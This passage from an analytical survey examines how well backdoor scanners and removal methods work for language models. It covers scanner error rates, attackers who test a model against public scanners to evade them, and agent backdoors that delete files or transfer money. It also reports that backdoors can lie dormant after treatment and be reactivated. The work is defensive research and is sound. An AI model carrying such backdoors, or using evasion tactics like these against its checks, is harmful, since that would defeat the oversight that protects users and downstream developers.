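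An error in the detection rate changes the estimated risk after a clean scan much more than an error in the false positive rate does. The 87.8% detection rate that Bullwinkel and colleagues measured is compatible with a true rate from 74% to 95%. The factor by which a clean scan multiplies the odds of a backdoor is five times as large at 74% as at 95%. Raising the false positive rate from zero to 21% increases that factor by only about a quarter. The false positive rate matters much more for interpreting a flag than for interpreting a clean scan.

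### Attackers who can try the scanner first

The formula should use the detection rate for the kinds of backdoor the model might have. A benchmark gives an average over the backdoors researchers chose to build. Suppose five of the ten backdoors in the first example produce a fixed sentence, which the scanner detects 90% of the time. The other five respond to a topic with varied text, and the scanner flags those models no more often than clean ones. On average it misses 5.4 of the ten backdoors, and about 90% of those missed are the varied kind. For the varied kind, the factor is exactly 1, so a clean result is no evidence against them, and running the same scanner again would not help.

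Many scanners are public, so an attacker can run one before uploading a model and has no reason to release a model it flags. Against that attacker, the scanner's detection rate may be close to zero, whatever its benchmark average. HTell caught only 10.7% of backdoored models on one task and 5.0% on another when the attackers knew how it worked. At those detection rates, if 0.1% of models are backdoored and the scanner flags 2% of models without a backdoor, a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor only to about 0.091% or 0.097%.

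Public scanners still have some use. Some attackers will not test their backdoors against them, and evading a scanner can make a backdoor less reliable. Haselhorst and colleagues found that their best-hidden backdoor stopped working on most prompts containing the trigger. A company could keep its scanner secret so that attackers cannot test against it, but then outside researchers could not check its error rates.

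### Adding a second scanner

If two scanners each miss 10% of backdoors and their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. If they miss exactly the same models, the second scanner adds nothing. For two scanners with the same miss rate m, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With m = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the result is 5.5%, so the second scanner removes a little less than half of the remaining risk instead of 90% of it. Meanwhile, false alarms can nearly double. If the company rejects any model that either scanner flags, and the false alarms are independent, it rejects about 396 clean models instead of 200.

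In TrojAI's final report, Reese and colleagues compared the scores of pairs of scanners in the first nine rounds, and the average correlation in each set of models was between 0.68 and 0.87. They suggest that scanners with similar errors may reinforce one another's mistakes. These correlations do not show how often two scanners missed the same backdoor, because they cover clean and backdoored models together, and two accurate scanners will usually agree by both being right. In a test where half the models have backdoors, two scanners with 90% detection, 2% false positives and independent errors would give yes-or-no verdicts with a correlation of 0.78.

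Reese and colleagues describe two programs that learned to merge the scores of the best scanners. On the test models, one of the two programs beat every individual scanner in all nine rounds, but on the holdout models a combination came first in only five. In the question-answering round of September 2021, one combination did slightly worse on the holdout models than giving every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor. The combinations had probably adapted too closely to the test models, and the analysts concluded that the best individual scanners were currently more reliable.

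Combining scanners that rely on different evidence should reduce the overlap in the backdoors they miss, but perhaps not by much. For example, BAIT and Microsoft's scanner search for different things, yet a backdoor with varied output could escape both.

### How far a missed backdoor can spread

Whether a 0.01% chance of a backdoor is acceptable can depend on how many people use the model. Suppose one model has a 0.05% chance of a backdoor and 100 users, and another has a 0.01% chance and a million users. The expected number of users exposed is 0.05 for the first model and 100 for the second, even though the second is less likely to have a backdoor. The figure of 100 is an average. The second model most likely exposes nobody, but there is a 0.01% chance that it exposes all million users at once.

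Models that other developers build on can expose even more people. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the high cost of training encourages developers to share and reuse models, so an attacker who compromises one popular model can affect many downstream users. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that when a few open models underlie a large share of applications, an unresolved flaw can make many of those applications fail in related ways. A backdoor in a base model would be such a flaw if it survived each developer's fine-tuning.

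The harm a backdoor can do also depends on what the model controls. A backdoored chatbot can mislead its user, while a backdoored agent can also take harmful actions itself. Huang and colleagues planted backdoors that made their test agents delete files, email an outsider, change a password or transfer money. The agents could do this because they had tools for ordinary office and banking tasks. If the user removed the banking tool, the backdoor would still be in the weights, but the agent could no longer transfer money directly. Limiting an agent's permissions can therefore reduce the risk when a scan can't rule out a backdoor.

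Even an unreliable backdoor can be dangerous in a heavily used model. Reese and colleagues note that a low attack success rate may be enough when the trigger appears many times or the model has many users. Such a backdoor may also be harder to notice, because planting it can take fewer poisoned examples. Suppose a trigger appears in one request in 100,000 and works 5% of the time. On average, a person who sends 20 requests a day would activate the backdoor about once in 270 years, while a service that handles a million requests a day would see it activated every two days.

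### Releases that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it when someone finds a backdoor. Once the weights are public, nobody can withdraw all the copies or make sure that they all receive safety updates, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A hub can disable the original page, but copies may remain on other services and users' computers. Tse and colleagues add that a fix reaches other applications only if their developers adopt it, and that the original developer can't see who is running the model or how.

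A missed backdoor is more harmful in an open release because developers have few controls once the weights are public. A developer who finds a backdoor before release can withhold the model, but afterwards can only warn users. Tse and colleagues argue that this lack of later control is a reason for developers to set stricter limits on dangerous capabilities before releasing open weights. The same reasoning favours a lower threshold for flagging a model before release, when a false alarm delays one model and the developer has the training records to investigate it.

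Tse and colleagues, of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese open-model developer Z.AI, say that nobody has yet set thresholds for acceptable risk specific to open-weight models. Their framework considers where people deploy a model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society can withstand the harm. It gives no formula for turning a scan result into a decision.

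A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. No published safety case appears to rely on a backdoor scan, and nobody seems to have published a numerical estimate of the risk that remains after a clean scan. Such an estimate would need a defensible base rate of backdoored models and a defensible detection rate against capable attackers, and the published experiments provide neither.

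### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user could try to remove possible backdoors from every model, whatever the scan found. Several removal methods from 2025 and 2026 don't require the user to know the trigger.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, found that a backdoor in a chat version of Llama 2 sat mainly in the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. The backdoor was stored redundantly and kept working unless they undid its changes to at least 12 consecutive blocks. An edit that removes only part of a backdoor may therefore leave the behaviour intact.

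Their method compares new backdoors planted in copies of the suspect model:

1. The defender makes six pairs of copies. Both copies in a pair receive the same clean training, and one also learns a new, known backdoor. Each pair has a different trigger and target behaviour.
2. Subtracting the weights of one copy from those of the other isolates the change caused by the new backdoor. Any older backdoor is in both copies and largely cancels out.
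3. Each small group of weights, called a channel, gets a score that is high if the new backdoors change it strongly and in a similar direction.
4. The defender resets the highest-scoring channels in the suspect model and fine-tunes it on about 200 clean examples to restore its ordinary performance.

The original backdoor should depend on some of the same channels. Li and Kim reset 3% of the MLP channels in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in the 13-billion-parameter model.

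*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler procedure, which is to plant one known backdoor with the same purpose as the suspected one, then train the model to respond safely to the known trigger. This works because backdoors with the same purpose tend to change a model's internal values in similar ways, even when their triggers are very different.

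The table shows how often the original trigger still worked. The first four rows are averages over five kinds of attack.

| Method and model | Target behaviour | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Kim, Llama 2, 7 billion | Changed sentiment | 28.2% | 30.0% | 2.1% |
| Li and Kim, Llama 2, 13 billion | Changed sentiment | 52.4% | 52.2% | 3.2% |
| Li and Kim, Llama 2, 7 billion | Refusal | 82.0% | 82.7% | 6.7% |
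| Li and Kim, Llama 2, 13 billion | Refusal | 84.8% | 87.8% | 26.5% |
| Iwahana, Llama 3.1, 8 billion, random string | Harmful answers | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Iwahana, Llama 3.1, 8 billion, Shakespearean style | Harmful answers | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Iwahana, Llama 3.1, 8 billion, sentence structure | Harmful answers | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

Both methods did much better than ordinary fine-tuning, and Iwahana and colleagues' method worked on a backdoor triggered by a writing style, which scanners that search for a fixed phrase could easily miss. But a refusal backdoor that still works on one attempt in four is useful to an attacker. Iwahana and colleagues also measured each rate on only 99 prompts, so even a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of 3%.

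The dummy method depends on guessing the attacker's purpose. When Iwahana and colleagues planted a dummy backdoor that made the model insult its user, removing the dummy did not reliably remove a backdoor that made the model give harmful answers. They suggest planting several dummies with different purposes, which would take more work and might reduce the model's quality. They did not test attackers who knew about the defence.

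Huang and colleagues had more success with backdoors that had different purposes in AI agents. When they used their two-step treatment on models with several planted backdoors, the success rate of the original backdoors fell below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. When the defender knew one of the original triggers and trained it away, the success rate of the other backdoors also fell below 5% in 52 of 60 results. The approach does not transfer to every system. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) applied a related defence to models that retrieve documents for AI search, and the defence removed the defender's own backdoor but not the original.

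Other methods report similar reductions:

- Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, blend the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model and add neutral background information to each prompt. This reduced attack success by up to 98% in tests on five language models. They assume a user who hired an outside company for the training and still has the original model and some clean training data.
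- *Backdoor Collapse*, published in 2026, also plants known backdoors and then trains the model to answer normally. It reports an average attack success rate of 4.41%.

Removing backdoors from every model makes sense only if the procedure does little harm to clean ones. Chen and colleagues found no loss of accuracy when they used Lethe on clean models. *Plato's Form* (2026) reports the same for a method that weakens weight changes resembling those in known backdoored models. Iwahana's procedure, however, lowered Mistral's helpfulness score from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's guardrails. Treatment also changes the weights, so the user would have to repeat any earlier safety tests.

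### Why removal leaves doubt

A low attack success rate means that the trigger no longer produces the measured behaviour, but the backdoor may still be partly there. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) examined image classifiers and CLIP models after various defences had cut attack success to nearly zero. Internally, many still processed inputs containing the trigger much as they had before the defence. The backdoors were often dormant, and an attacker could reactivate them. Huang and colleagues saw a milder sign of the same problem in a language model. After treatment, it completed the user's task correctly, but its middle layers still showed traces of recognising the old trigger.

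The choice of defence affects how easily a backdoor returns. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that defences based on pruning, which deletes selected weights or units, suppressed the backdoor behaviour but left its underlying structure in the weights. A little more training on poisoned data then restored the behaviour. When a method removed the structure itself, the backdoor returned much more slowly. This matters most to people who keep fine-tuning a model on unchecked data.

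Attack success rate can also make a defence look more effective than it is. A blog post, *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, points out that a low rate shows only that the model stopped giving one specific response. In its test on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the setting with the lowest attack success rate was less effective than others once the count included differently worded refusals. Iwahana and colleagues also identified refusals by searching for keywords, so they could have misclassified unhelpful or unusual answers.

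Researchers know the triggers they planted, so they can try them before and after the treatment. Someone who downloads an unfamiliar model doesn't know its triggers and has to rely on success rates from other people's backdoors. In the first invented example, a treatment that removes 90% of backdoors would reduce the one missed by the better scanner to an average of 0.1. This holds only if backdoors that escape the scanner are as easy to remove as the rest, which no published experiment has established.
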